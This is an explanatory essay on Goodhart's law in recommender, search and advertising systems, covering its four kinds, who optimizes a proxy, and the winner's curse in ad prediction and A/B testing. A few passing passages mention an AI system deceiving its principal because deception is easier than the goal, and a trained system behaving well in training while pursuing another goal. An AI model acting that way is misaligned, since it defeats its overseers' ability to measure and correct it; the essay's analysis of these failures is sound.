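# Goodhart's law in recommender, search and advertising systems: which kind of failure, and who is optimizing

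## What is Goodhart's law, and what are its four kinds?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once people or machines optimize for the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former adviser to the Bank of England, who made the observation about the money supply in 1975. Writers on education, public policy and artificial intelligence have since extended it to almost any number that people try to increase, including those used to choose which video, web page or advertisement a person sees.

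For example, Business Insider reports that in early 2011 the engineers in charge of YouTube's recommendations told their machine-learning system to maximize clicks. Views rose, and the team at first took that for success. Then they noticed that people were moving from video to video without finishing them. YouTube later gave the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The person clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise the match, finds a fan talking about it in a bedroom, and keeps trying other videos until the footage turns up, adding a view with each disappointing video. When YouTube built watch time (which videos people watch, and for how long) into its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%.

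Watch time was also an imperfect measure of viewers' happiness. YouTube told creators in 2012 that more viewing signalled happier viewers, and it reported that total viewing time had risen immediately after the change. That rise is weak evidence that viewers were happier, because the system now chose videos to increase viewing time. YouTube has since conceded that people can regret staying up late watching random videos, and Fortune (2019) reported that the company was developing a "quality watch time" metric but had not yet decided how it would work.

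### From monetary policy to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Many of them picked a monetary aggregate, a total of certain kinds of money such as cash and bank deposits, and tried to control that instead. Each country chose the aggregate with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, says that the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

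Goodhart stated the law in a paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) lists the paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart meant the line as a joke and had only limited evidence for it. Decades later he told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that this throwaway line had made him better known than hundreds of more serious articles.

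The usual explanation of the monetary case is that banks adapt. McIntyre (2000) cites an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial assets, so controlling one kind of money sends business into another. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target may also change their own behaviour, or ignore manipulation they see by the banks, so that they can claim to have met it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its most familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

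Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, had reached a similar law. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught the answers to specific test items. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's in one respect, because it also covers damage to the process being measured, in this case the teaching. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently.

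All these versions describe a break in the link between measure and goal, but they are vague about how it happens. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed "(at least) four" separate mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a December 2017 post on the forum LessWrong. The policy researcher David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper, as MIRI's *New paper* announced. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) added formal models and several subtypes. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed.

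### Goal, proxy and pressure

The principal is the party that uses a metric, and the goal is what that party wants, which usually nobody can measure directly. The proxy is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. YouTube, for example, was a principal that wanted satisfied viewers and counted clicks at first and later minutes watched. Manheim and Garrabrant call the principal the "regulator". The optimizer is whoever or whatever searches for high scores on the proxy, and it need not be the principal. It may be a trained model, a team whose pay depends on the number, or an outside creator, site owner, advertiser or fraudster who acts on the platform's metric for their own ends. According to Fortune, YouTube used the same metrics to guide both staff pay and its recommendation software.

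Optimization pressure is how hard the optimizer searches. Picking the video with the most predicted clicks exerts far more pressure when there are several billion candidates than when there are ten. Manheim and Garrabrant say Goodhart effects matter more when the search is more powerful, so they consider the problem especially critical for AI.

An optimizer can get a high proxy score by selection or by intervention. Selection means choosing among existing options by their score without changing them, as when a basketball coach measures the applicants and takes the tallest. Intervention means acting on the world to change the score, as when the coach hands out thick-soled shoes before measuring the applicants. A recommender that ranks existing videos is selecting, while an engineer who makes the next video play automatically is intervening on watch time, which may rise even if nobody likes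 the videos more. Over time the two become hard to separate, because how a platform ranks today's videos affects what creators make next month.

### The four kinds

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high measurement error. Height helps at basketball, but the best player at the time of Garrabrant's post was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse. Garrabrant regards this kind as the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy differs from the goal. The option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, but it is less good than its score suggests. The central banks of the 1970s may have had a version of this problem, because if a bank picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, some of that steadiness was probably luck.

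In extremal Goodhart, the link between proxy and goal fails at values far from those where anyone observed it. Within the ordinary range of heights, taller people tend to make better basketball players. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A scout who had only observed people of ordinary height would have had no evidence that the link fails at Wadlow's height.

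Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, observes that tall people are good at basketball, and starts practising. Here height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other examples. Practice improves the person's skill but does not make them taller. Garrabrant's test for this kind is to stop intervening and only look for cases where the proxy is already high. In this example the failure then disappears, because someone who picks skilled players out of a crowd will find tall people. In 2017 he could not think of a good example from AI, and he thought such errors were easy to avoid.

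In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal exploits the principal's use of the proxy. For example, aspiring professional players who know that scouts look for height might lie about theirs. Garrabrant calls this the primary mechanism behind the original law, and the banks' new kinds of asset fit that reading well.

### How platforms turn a proxy into a ranking

A recommender chooses what to show a user who has not asked for anything in particular. The goal is a feed that people find worthwhile, and the usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Twitter published its formula in 2023, a first for a major social media platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each post, machine-learned models predict the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies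 each probability by a weight, adds the results and ranks posts by the total. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics cited a reading of the weights by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answers for 75. By that arithmetic, a 4% chance of a reply adds more to a post's score than a certain retweet, and an angry reply counts the same as a grateful one. In the code that the company, now X, released in January 2026, a newer model makes the predictions, but according to xAI the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

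YouTube tries to get closer to measuring satisfaction by asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how viewers who weren't surveyed would answer. It checks these predictions against some survey answers that it holds back from training. A ranking based on the predictions therefore relies on an estimate of a survey answer, which is itself a proxy for satisfaction.

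A search engine gathers copies of pages in advance. When someone enters a query, it finds the pages that match, scores them and sorts them by score. The goal is to give searchers what they were looking for, but no engine can observe that directly, so the score relies on proxies such as how well a page's words fit the query, or the number and standing of the other sites that link to it. Google based its early ranking on links, reasoning that site owners who link to a page are vouching for it. That reasoning holds best while few people create links to change the ranking. Search within a platform works the same way but uses other signals. In October 2012, YouTube extended its new metric from suggested videos to search and described the early result as "less clicking, more watching" (The Next Web, 2012).

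An ad auction runs just before an ad appears. In the common pay-per-click design, each advertiser bids what it will pay for a click, a model predicts how likely the user is to click on each ad, and the platform ranks the ads by the product of the two, often with an adjustment for quality. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 and has a predicted click rate of 1%, while another bids $1 and has a rate of 3%. The first ad is worth two cents per showing to the platform and the second is worth three, so the second wins. Clicks are a proxy for both the advertiser's goal and the platform's. The advertiser wants customers it would not otherwise have had, and the platform wants lasting revenue, which depends on advertisers finding such customers and on users tolerating the ads. Many advertisers now bid for recorded purchases instead of clicks. Purchases are a closer proxy for what advertisers want, but they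 include purchases by people who would have bought anyway.

### Three kinds of how and one of who

Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart are defined by how the link between proxy and goal breaks, but adversarial Goodhart is defined by who breaks it. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore classify a teacher who changes pupils' grades according to the teacher's role. If the teacher is the principal, the one who wanted to measure learning, they treat the case as causal, because changing the grades does not change what pupils have learned. If the teacher is an agent working under someone else's metric, they treat the same act as adversarial. They also write that other agents cause failures through any of the first three mechanisms, which leaves open whether adversarial Goodhart is a separate kind.

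The Wimbledon video also fits under either heading. A system that ranks by clicks would have favoured its misleading thumbnail even if the fan in the bedroom had never thought about the ranking. Once creators knew what the ranking rewarded, they could make such thumbnails on purpose. Much of the record of failed metrics on platforms comes from that second situation, in which outsiders with different goals look for weaknesses in a score. A single AI agent pursuing a proxy may have no outsider working against it. Whether the platform record can predict the agent's behaviour depends on whether the recorded failures require outsiders or whether any sufficiently hard search would have found them.

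## Who is optimizing, and does that change the kind of failure?

On a platform there are four candidates for the role of optimizer: the learned ranking model, the firm, outside actors and users.

### Four possible optimizers

The learned ranking model does the most searching. It works mostly by selection, because it can choose among videos but can't edit them or redesign the page.

The firm picks the proxy, sets the weights and decides which changes to launch. Platforms often decide with an A/B test, which compares the metric between users shown a new version and users shown the old one. Choosing the best of fifty tested versions is selection, and launching it is an intervention. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, argue that current business practices make metric failures worse, which is a good reason to count the firm, and not only the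 algorithm, as an optimizer. The firm is usually also the principal, but its employees may have different goals. For example, a team whose bonus depends on watch time has much the same incentive as a creator whose income depends on it.

Outside actors can use many methods to raise a score, but they mainly control their own material. A creator can rewrite a title, buy clicks or upload the same clip many times. Outside actors do this because a high score brings money or attention, so their effort depends on the platform continuing to reward the score.

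Users mostly respond without optimizing. Someone who clicks on a thumbnail isn't trying to raise its click rate, and the platform gets its data from millions of such clicks. Some users do optimize, such as people who like posts they don't care about in order to steer their feed, or fans who replay a song to push it up a chart.

### Is adversarial Goodhart a kind of its own?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019), a LessWrong post, raises three objections to Garrabrant's split. Adversarial Goodhart seems too broad to be useful. It is also defined in terms of agents, while the other kinds are defined statistically. Finally, regressional Goodhart may not be an example of Goodhart's law.

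The critic had softened on the first two by the time of the post. Mixing definitions makes it hard to show that the four kinds never overlap and leave nothing out, but the critic had come to doubt that any single formalism would do better. The critic also decided to keep the adversarial kind and divide it further. One proposed group is corrupted reports. For example, Fannie Mae and other companies gave executives bonuses for reporting higher earnings, and the executives inflated the earnings statements, so the people gaming the metric were inside the firm. The critic wasn't sure whether this belongs in the same group as an AI system that deceives its principal because deception is easier than achieving the goal.

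Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, found the same overlap when they tried to match the four kinds to another classification of AI safety problems. They matched regressional and extremal Goodhart to flaws in designing an objective, and causal Goodhart to tampering. They could not place adversarial Goodhart in just one category, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal.

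Manheim answered in the comments under *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*. He agreed that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other kinds, and said that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged this. But he argued that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures, which misaligned goals or poor coordination bring about. He had set this out in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which lists five modes:

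- **Accidental steering:** Several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not expect. Each may push by a safe amount, while the pushes together carry the system past the point where the metric tracks the goal. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
- **Coordination failure:** Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists competing for grants use up time that could have gone into research.
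- **Adversarial optimization:** An opponent looks for cases that the victim's model handles badly. A chess engine may choose the openings in which its opponent is weakest.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** An opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. Posting false reviews is spoofing, and discouraging unhappy customers from posting reviews is filtering.
- **Goal co-option:** An opponent controls the computer system that the victim relies on, and changes its reward, its training labels or its output.

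The first two modes don't require anyone to be hostile. The others aren't sharply separated. Manheim first proposed the list in a post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, where he hoped the modes were exhaustive and did not overlap, but wasn't sure of either. One of his examples appears under goal co-option in the post and under adversarial optimization in the paper.

That example comes from Manheim and Garrabrant, who named it after Campbell's law. It shows how an outsider can use someone else's search. The principal's proxy equals its goal plus an unrelated feature, X. The outsider looks for states in which its own goal multiplied by X is high. Suppose X is how alarming a video's title is, and a creator wants to sell vitamin pills. The creator puts the sales pitch in the videos with the most alarming titles. Alarming titles attract clicks, so a site that selects for clicks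 also selects for vitamin pitches. If the site ignored clicks, this placement would achieve nothing in particular. Manheim calls the creator's choice "purely parasitic" because it works only because the principal is selecting too.

Manheim's reply is convincing about the mechanism, because here the creator exploits an error that the proxy already contained. But the outsider still affects which defences work. The same paper discusses ways to limit optimization, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring options instead of always taking the highest. Manheim thinks such methods can help prevent accidental overoptimization but are not an effective defence against agents who exploit the system. For example, if spammers have filled the top 1% of a ranking, a quantilizer that picks from that 1% will mostly return spam.

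### Separating the mechanism from what sets it off

Kai Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a paper for a Stanford class on AI alignment, proposes a cleaner division between the mechanisms by which a proxy fails and the processes that set them off. A process is naive if an agent is honestly trying to raise the proxy, and adversarial if the agent exploits the proxy for a different goal that conflicts with the principal's. Either process can work through any of the mechanisms.

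Fronsdal defines the mechanisms by comparing, at each point in training, the direction in which a small change to an AI system's parameters would raise the proxy fastest with the direction that would raise the goal fastest. He calls the cosine of the angle between them the "optimization efficiency". If it is 1, the two directions are the same. If it is below 1, part of the change that raises the proxy does nothing for the goal, and this is his regressional mechanism. If it falls below 0 for some stretch of training, raising the proxy lowers the goal, and this is his extremal mechanism.

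He then splits causal Goodhart into tampering and generalization. In tampering, the agent makes a change that raises either the proxy or the goal but lowers the other or leaves it unchanged. In generalization, something other than the agent, such as a difference between a simulation and the real world, changes the link between the proxy and the goal.

In a small experiment, Fronsdal trained a neural network on ten data points from a noisy straight-line relationship. Its error on those points kept falling, but its error on separate test data fell for the first ten passes through the training data and then began to rise, as the angle between the two directions went past 90 degrees. Fronsdal classes this as extremal. But the network was learning errors that came from noise in the data, so the experiment also shows that a regressional problem can become extremal under more optimization pressure.

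Fronsdal says it is an open question whether anyone can always tell naive from adversarial failures. His adversary may be an outsider, but it may also be the trained system itself, if the system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. "Adversarial" therefore describes a conflict between goals, and a full account still has to identify whose goals conflict.

### Does noise count?

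The remaining objection is that regressional Goodhart is just the obvious fact that imperfect measurement leads to imperfect choices. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that, contrary to Strathern's wording, height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability but does not become a worse one when a scout uses it, as long as seven-footers are still better on average than shorter players. It would keep the name Goodhart for losses beyond those that imperfect measurement already implies.

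The arithmetic supports the critic in the simplest case, where the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, and the goal and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. A video that scores 10 points above average will then be 5 points better than average, on average, and one that scores 20 points above will be 10 points better. Half of any gain in score is error, but a higher-scoring video is still better on average. This doesn't fit well with Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition, which requires optimization to make the relationship between goal and proxy collapse.

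Other kinds of noise are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, in which it is harmful. Goodhart's law is more likely to apply when the tail is long, because the highest scores can then come mostly from huge errors.

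So a platform can't dismiss noise without knowing how its measurement errors are distributed. Even the harmless version costs money if the firm believes the inflated score and launches something worthless. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and recommend Bayes' rule. In the bell-curve example, that means halving each video's measured lead over the average.

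### Three mechanisms and four optimizers

If noise is included, the three mechanisms are noise, extreme range and causal break. Fronsdal's generalization is excluded because nobody's optimization causes it. Any of the four optimizers can in principle trigger any of the three mechanisms. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* uses a comparable grid, based on which part of a causal model was wrong and why. In that grid, opponents who optimize against someone are only one reason why a once-correct model goes out of date.

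The table gives a typical failure for each combination and rates the public evidence for it on real platforms.

| Mechanism | Ranking model | Firm | Outside actors | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Puts an item first because it overestimated the item's score. *Partial* | Launches the tested version that got lucky. *Strong* | Upload many near-copies and wait for one to get lucky. *Thin* | Choose a product with a perfect rating from three people. *Thin* |
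| Extreme range | Finds rare items that score far above those in its training data. *Partial* | Raises a weight or the number of ads beyond tested levels. *Partial* | Build pages with far more keywords or links than an ordinary page has. *Strong* | Rarely push a score that far. *Thin* |
| Causal break | Changes what people want so that they click more. *Thin and disputed* | Adds prompts that increase use without making people happier. *Strong* | Buy clicks, links or reviews. *Strong* | Like things insincerely to steer a feed. *Thin* |

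The ratings don't measure how often each failure happens. Platforms have reasons to publicize their fights with spammers, and outsiders can often inspect spam pages. A ranking model's errors usually appear only in internal data, so the column for outside actors probably looks fuller than it should by comparison.

Who is optimizing affects which kind of failure is likely, because optimizers have different powers. Krakovna and Kumar associate regressional and extremal Goodhart with selection, and causal Goodhart with a system that acts on its environment. A ranking model that can only reorder videos has few ways to produce causal Goodhart, while a product team has more because it can redesign the page. Manheim wrote in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) that causal mistakes were rare in the AI systems of the time because people used their own understanding of cause and effect to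 choose which actions a system could take. He expected such mistakes to appear once people deployed more general systems and let them act more freely.

### Tests for placing a case

A site can start by picking moderately high scorers instead of the very highest. If the failure disappears, it probably came from the extreme range of scores. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example of why this works. Points are scattered inside a large circle, where height is the proxy and distance to the right is the goal, and higher points tend to be further right. Someone draws some points at random and keeps the highest. At first, drawing more points improves both proxy and goal. But with enough draws, the highest point will be near the very top of the circle, where no point can be far to the right, so its goal value will be only about average.

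Noise and causal breaks can both persist under mild optimization pressure. For example, a bought click is worthless to the principal even if the video's click total stays ordinary. The test is also more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can predict the breaking point, so good results at today's pressure don't show that slightly more pressure would be safe.

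Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is to stop intervening and only select. Suppose a site adds autoplay and watch time stops tracking satisfaction. Analysts could check whether, in sessions before the change, the people who watched longest were also the most satisfied. If they were, autoplay probably broke the correlation. The comparison has to cover a short period, before creators adapt to the ranking. A firm that is wrong about cause and effect can also fail while only selecting, but Manheim and Garrabrant count those failures as regressional or extremal.

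The third test is whether the failure goes away when the platform stops rewarding high scores or hides the metric. If it does, outsiders were probably causing it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests secrecy as a defence against adversaries who are not superintelligent, and gives the example of not telling employees how their employer evaluates them. Secrecy is an unreliable test on a platform because creators can work out much of the metric by watching which content rises. Removing the reward is more decisive, but it also discourages honest creators, so analysts should measure the share of bad material as well as the amount. To tell whether the firm or the model is causing the failure, they can reverse a product launch while keeping the ranking model, or replace the model while keeping the product.

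### An invented example

In this invented example, the operators of a video site want viewers to be glad they watched. As a proxy, they use the click rate, the percentage of showings that lead to a click.

The firm tests 100 new page layouts. Each test compares 10,000 showings of the new layout with 10,000 of the old one, which has a click rate of 5%. None of the new layouts affects the click rate. By chance alone, the best of them will typically look about 0.8 percentage points better than the old one, and the firm launches it. This is a noise failure, and it occurs even under mild optimization pressure. If the firm had tested only ten layouts, the best would still typically have looked about 0.5 points better. If the firm repeated the winning test with new viewers, most or all of the gain would typically disappear.

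The ranking model fails differently. When the site chose its metric, most videos had click rates between 2% and 10%, and viewers were happier with the videos near the top of that range. The model now searches a billion videos and fills the front page with those that have click rates of 30%. Many of these have a thumbnail that the site took automatically from a random frame, and viewers are disappointed because the frame happens to suggest something that isn't in the video. This failure goes away if the model picks videos with click rates of 8% to 10%. Ending payments to creators would not help, because no creator chose the frames.

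A creator hires a company to click on her videos, and their click rate rises from 4% to 9%. Reducing the optimization pressure doesn't help, because 9% is within the ordinary range. Videos that reach 9% without bought clicks still please viewers, which suggests the failure is causal. The creator stops buying clicks when the site stops paying for popular videos.

Real cases are harder to separate because the optimizers learn from each other. Suppose other creators notice which accidental thumbnails did well and start staging similar ones. Ending the payments would then remove many of the staged thumbnails, but the model would keep selecting the accidental ones. The remaining disappointment would roughly measure how much of the failure did not depend on outsiders optimizing.

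## What goes wrong when a platform selects on a noisy score?

Regressional Goodhart only requires a noisy score, meaning one that is right on average but wrong by some amount for each item. It can happen even when nobody games the score.

### How much of a high score to believe

Halving an item's lead over the average is right only if the goal and the noise have the same spread. For the general rule, let the proxy M equal the goal G plus independent noise that averages zero, with G and the noise both following bell curves.

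The variance of M (the square of its standard deviation) is then the variance of G plus the variance of the noise. The covariance of G and M, a measure of how much they move together, is just the variance of G, because the noise moves independently. With bell curves, the expected value of G for a known M lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of M. This gives:

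expected G = average + w × (M − average), where w = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The weight w is the fraction of an item's lead that the platform should treat as real. It is close to 1 if there is little noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of the goal, w is 0.1.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 candidate ads. Their true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the top score will be about 4.6. Since w is 0.5, the expected true value of that ad is only about 2.3.

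| Candidate ads | Average top score | Average true value of the top-scoring ad | Average true value of the best ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

More candidates mean a better ad and a bigger disappointment.

### The right choice with the wrong forecast

Picking the ad with the top score is still the right choice here, because the line slopes upward. The platform loses about 0.95 by not knowing which of the 1,000 ads is really best, but no rule that uses only the scores can do better.

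Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the error in the forecast from the loss due to the choice. The top score exceeds the chosen ad's true value by 2.29 and the best ad's true value by 1.34. The difference between those two gaps is the 0.95, which they call regret. In their simulations of A/B tests, choosing the option with the highest raw average kept regret low, but correcting the averages mattered for the forecast. When the options were similar, cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data for choosing and for measuring, gave the least biased forecasts. Corrections can also make an estimate so uncertain that a firm no longer knows whether the winner beats its existing product.

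The choice itself can be wrong if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new ad scores 4 with a noise variance of 4, and a familiar ad scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. If true values again have a variance of 1, the new ad's expected value is 0.8 and the familiar ad's is 1.6, so the platform should pick the familiar ad despite its lower score.

Even when the platform makes the right choice, a wrong forecast does damage if someone spends money based on it. A platform that relies on a score of 4.6 will pay 3 to show an ad worth 2.3.

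*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this disappointment its name. In one of its examples, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will get 0.85 less than they expected, on average. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, which was still the case after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The weight w is the simplest version of this adjustment.

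### Ads that a model picks for their predicted clicks

Advertising is a good place to look for this bias, because a company can compare the clicks it predicted with the clicks it got. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) studies demand-side platforms, which bid for ad slots on behalf of many advertisers. When a slot comes up, a model predicts the value of each of the platform's ads, often as a click rate. The platform picks the ads with the highest predictions and bases its bids on those predictions. The paper calls the resulting overestimate maximization bias.

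A platform that picks the ad with the highest predicted click rate can overestimate that ad's click rate, even if the model is right on average about every ad. Suppose two ads each have a true click rate of 50%, and for each the model independently predicts either 40% or 60% with equal probability. At least one prediction is 60% three times out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is 55%.

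Fan and colleagues then tested a click model released by Meta, using 15 million records from a public dataset of the advertising company Criteo. The model predicted 3.23% more clicks than people made among the 2% of test records with the highest predictions, and 3.94% more among the top 10%. Standard calibration methods, which adjust predictions to match observed clicks, still left an excess of 1.6% to 2.3%, and Fan and colleagues attribute most of that to maximization bias.

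Their own correction trains the model twice with different random settings and uses the disagreement between the two copies to estimate the noise in the predictions. It then multiplies each prediction's distance from the average by the same factor, which is 1 minus the noise's share of the total variance. This factor is the same as w, though they apply it on a transformed scale. Used alone, the correction turned the excess into a shortfall of less than half a percent, which could easily be chance. It changes the bids but not the ranking of the ads.

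This was not a live auction. Fan and colleagues also removed some of the test records that another model predicted people would click, to imitate the weaker pool of ads that a real platform chooses from, and this may have caused some of the original 3%. A simulation with invented data gives cleaner evidence because its model had the correct form. The model's predictions were also noisier, since it had only 3,000 training examples. The excess in the top 2% was 8.55% before the correction and 0.06% after it.

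The ranking model is the optimizer here, and there is no adversary, because the ads were old records that no advertiser could change in response. Advertisers may still overpay. If a platform bids in proportion to predicted clicks, a prediction that is 3% too high means paying 3% too much for each showing, whether or not the clicks lead to sales that the advertiser would have made anyway.

### Experiments that a firm picks for their gains

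In A/B testing the firm is the optimizer, and it may add up the measured gains from launched changes to judge how much a team has achieved. In *Winner's Curse* (2018), Lee and Shen, two researchers at Airbnb, studied the bias in such totals. According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, they examined how adding up only the statistically significant results inflates the total, and proposed estimators that adjust for it.

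Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* builds on their ideas to derive the bias for each launched feature, which depends on the noise, the feature's true effect and the launch threshold. Suppose a firm launches a feature if its measured effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the noise. A feature whose true effect is one standard error will pass about 17% of the time, and when it does, its measured effect will average about 2.5 times the true effect. A feature whose true effect is three standard errors will pass about 85% of the time, and its measured effect will then average only about 9% too high. Tests with more users have smaller standard errors, so their results are less biased.

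Kessler applied the w formula to the A/B tests that Amazon ran in 2023, using an undisclosed engagement metric as the proxy. The corrected total for launched features was nearly 60% smaller than the simple sum. The correction also changed how the twelve product groups compared, because some groups' tests were noisier. One group lost about half its share of the total and another gained around 40%. A company that gives staff and money to the groups with the biggest measured gains would have given some of them to the wrong groups.

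The 60% is an estimate, since Amazon doesn't know the true effects. It rests on the assumptions that true effects follow a bell curve and that the tests don't affect each other. Kessler simulated several errors in the bell curve, and the correction made the bias worse only when the company understated the variance of the true effects more than fourfold.

Repeating the tests with more users is more convincing because it doesn't require a guess about the true effects. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of four popular website changes, including rounded buttons and faster pages, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.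 Kohavi and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that many of the original tests were too small, although some of the changes may work better under other conditions. People also tend to publicize their best results, so public claims are probably more exaggerated than a firm's full internal records.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias persists even with an infinite number of tests of the same size. The bias can also mislead a firm that uses old tests to choose a rule for future launches, because a rule that exploits chance correlations will look good on the tests that contained them.

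Larger tests help, but they require more users or more time. Even with millions of users, Kohavi and colleagues could not measure effects on revenue per user or on purchases precisely enough in a practical amount of time. They used click rates and additions to shopping carts instead. A firm that does the same gets a proxy that is less noisy but further from what it wants, so it may replace a regressional problem with a causal one.

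### When more selection does harm

So far, more selection has always led to a better choice, but it can lead to a worse one if the noise includes rare, very large errors. Suppose that one in a thousand of the ads from before has a logging fault that adds 20 to its score. With 10 candidates, a faulty ad will rarely be among them, and the chosen ad will be worth about 1.1 on average. With 100 candidates, the average rises to about 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, it falls to about 1.0, because there is a 63% chance that at least one ad is faulty, and a faulty ad will outscore all the sound ones. A routine check of the overall correlation between score and value would give little warning, because the faults lower it only from 0.71 to 0.65.

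El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the general case of how the correlation between proxy and goal changes among the top-scoring items as the selector keeps a smaller fraction of them. In their weak version of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero, and in their strong version it becomes negative.

If the goal and the noise both follow bell curves, the correlation between score and goal among the top items approaches zero, but extremely slowly. The expected value of the goal keeps rising, so further selection is still useful in this "weak" case. If the noise is exponential, which makes large errors more common, and the goal has an upper limit, the expected value of the goal rises and then levels off, after which more selection neither helps nor harms.

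The strong law holds when the noise follows a power law, which makes huge errors even more common. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1 and the platform accepts only scores above 1,000. Nearly all of such a score must be error, so a worthless item is almost as likely to reach it as an excellent one. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the expected value of the goal first rises with selection, then drops sharply and ends at the level that random choice would give.

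If the noise is independent of the goal, any harm is limited to losing earlier gains, because accepting only items above some score can't be worse on average than picking at random. It can be worse than random if the largest errors occur among the worst items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Something similar might happen on a platform if the most harmful posts also had the most variable click counts.

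A high correlation between the proxy and the goal doesn't rule out the strong law. By their rough formulas, a platform with a correlation of 0.98 can safely narrow its selection to the top five items in a million if the noise follows a bell curve, but only to the top 20% if the noise has a heavy tail. Safely selecting the top 1% with heavy-tailed noise would require a correlation of 0.99995. Milder selection is therefore a remedy for heavy-tailed noise, but with bell-curve noise it only makes the disappointment smaller.

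When the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy becomes more reliable at the top. A few videos are vastly better than the rest, and such videos are more common than equally large errors, so the highest scores belong mostly to excellent videos. If the errors have the heavier tail, the failure may appear only under strong selection. In one calculation it appeared only when the selector was choosing about one item in four million, but a recommender that fills a front page from a billion videos is more selective than that.

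El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a firm that chooses a recommender by testing it on a model of a user. The user's tastes drift towards whatever the recommender has shown, and the test underestimates this drift. Test results and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. But of 100,000 candidates, the one that tested best gave a satisfaction score of 986, while the highest score any candidate gave was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real platforms. Their satisfaction formula gives enormous scores for near-perfect matches, which helps to produce the extremes. The error also comes from a wrong assumption about the user rather than random noise.

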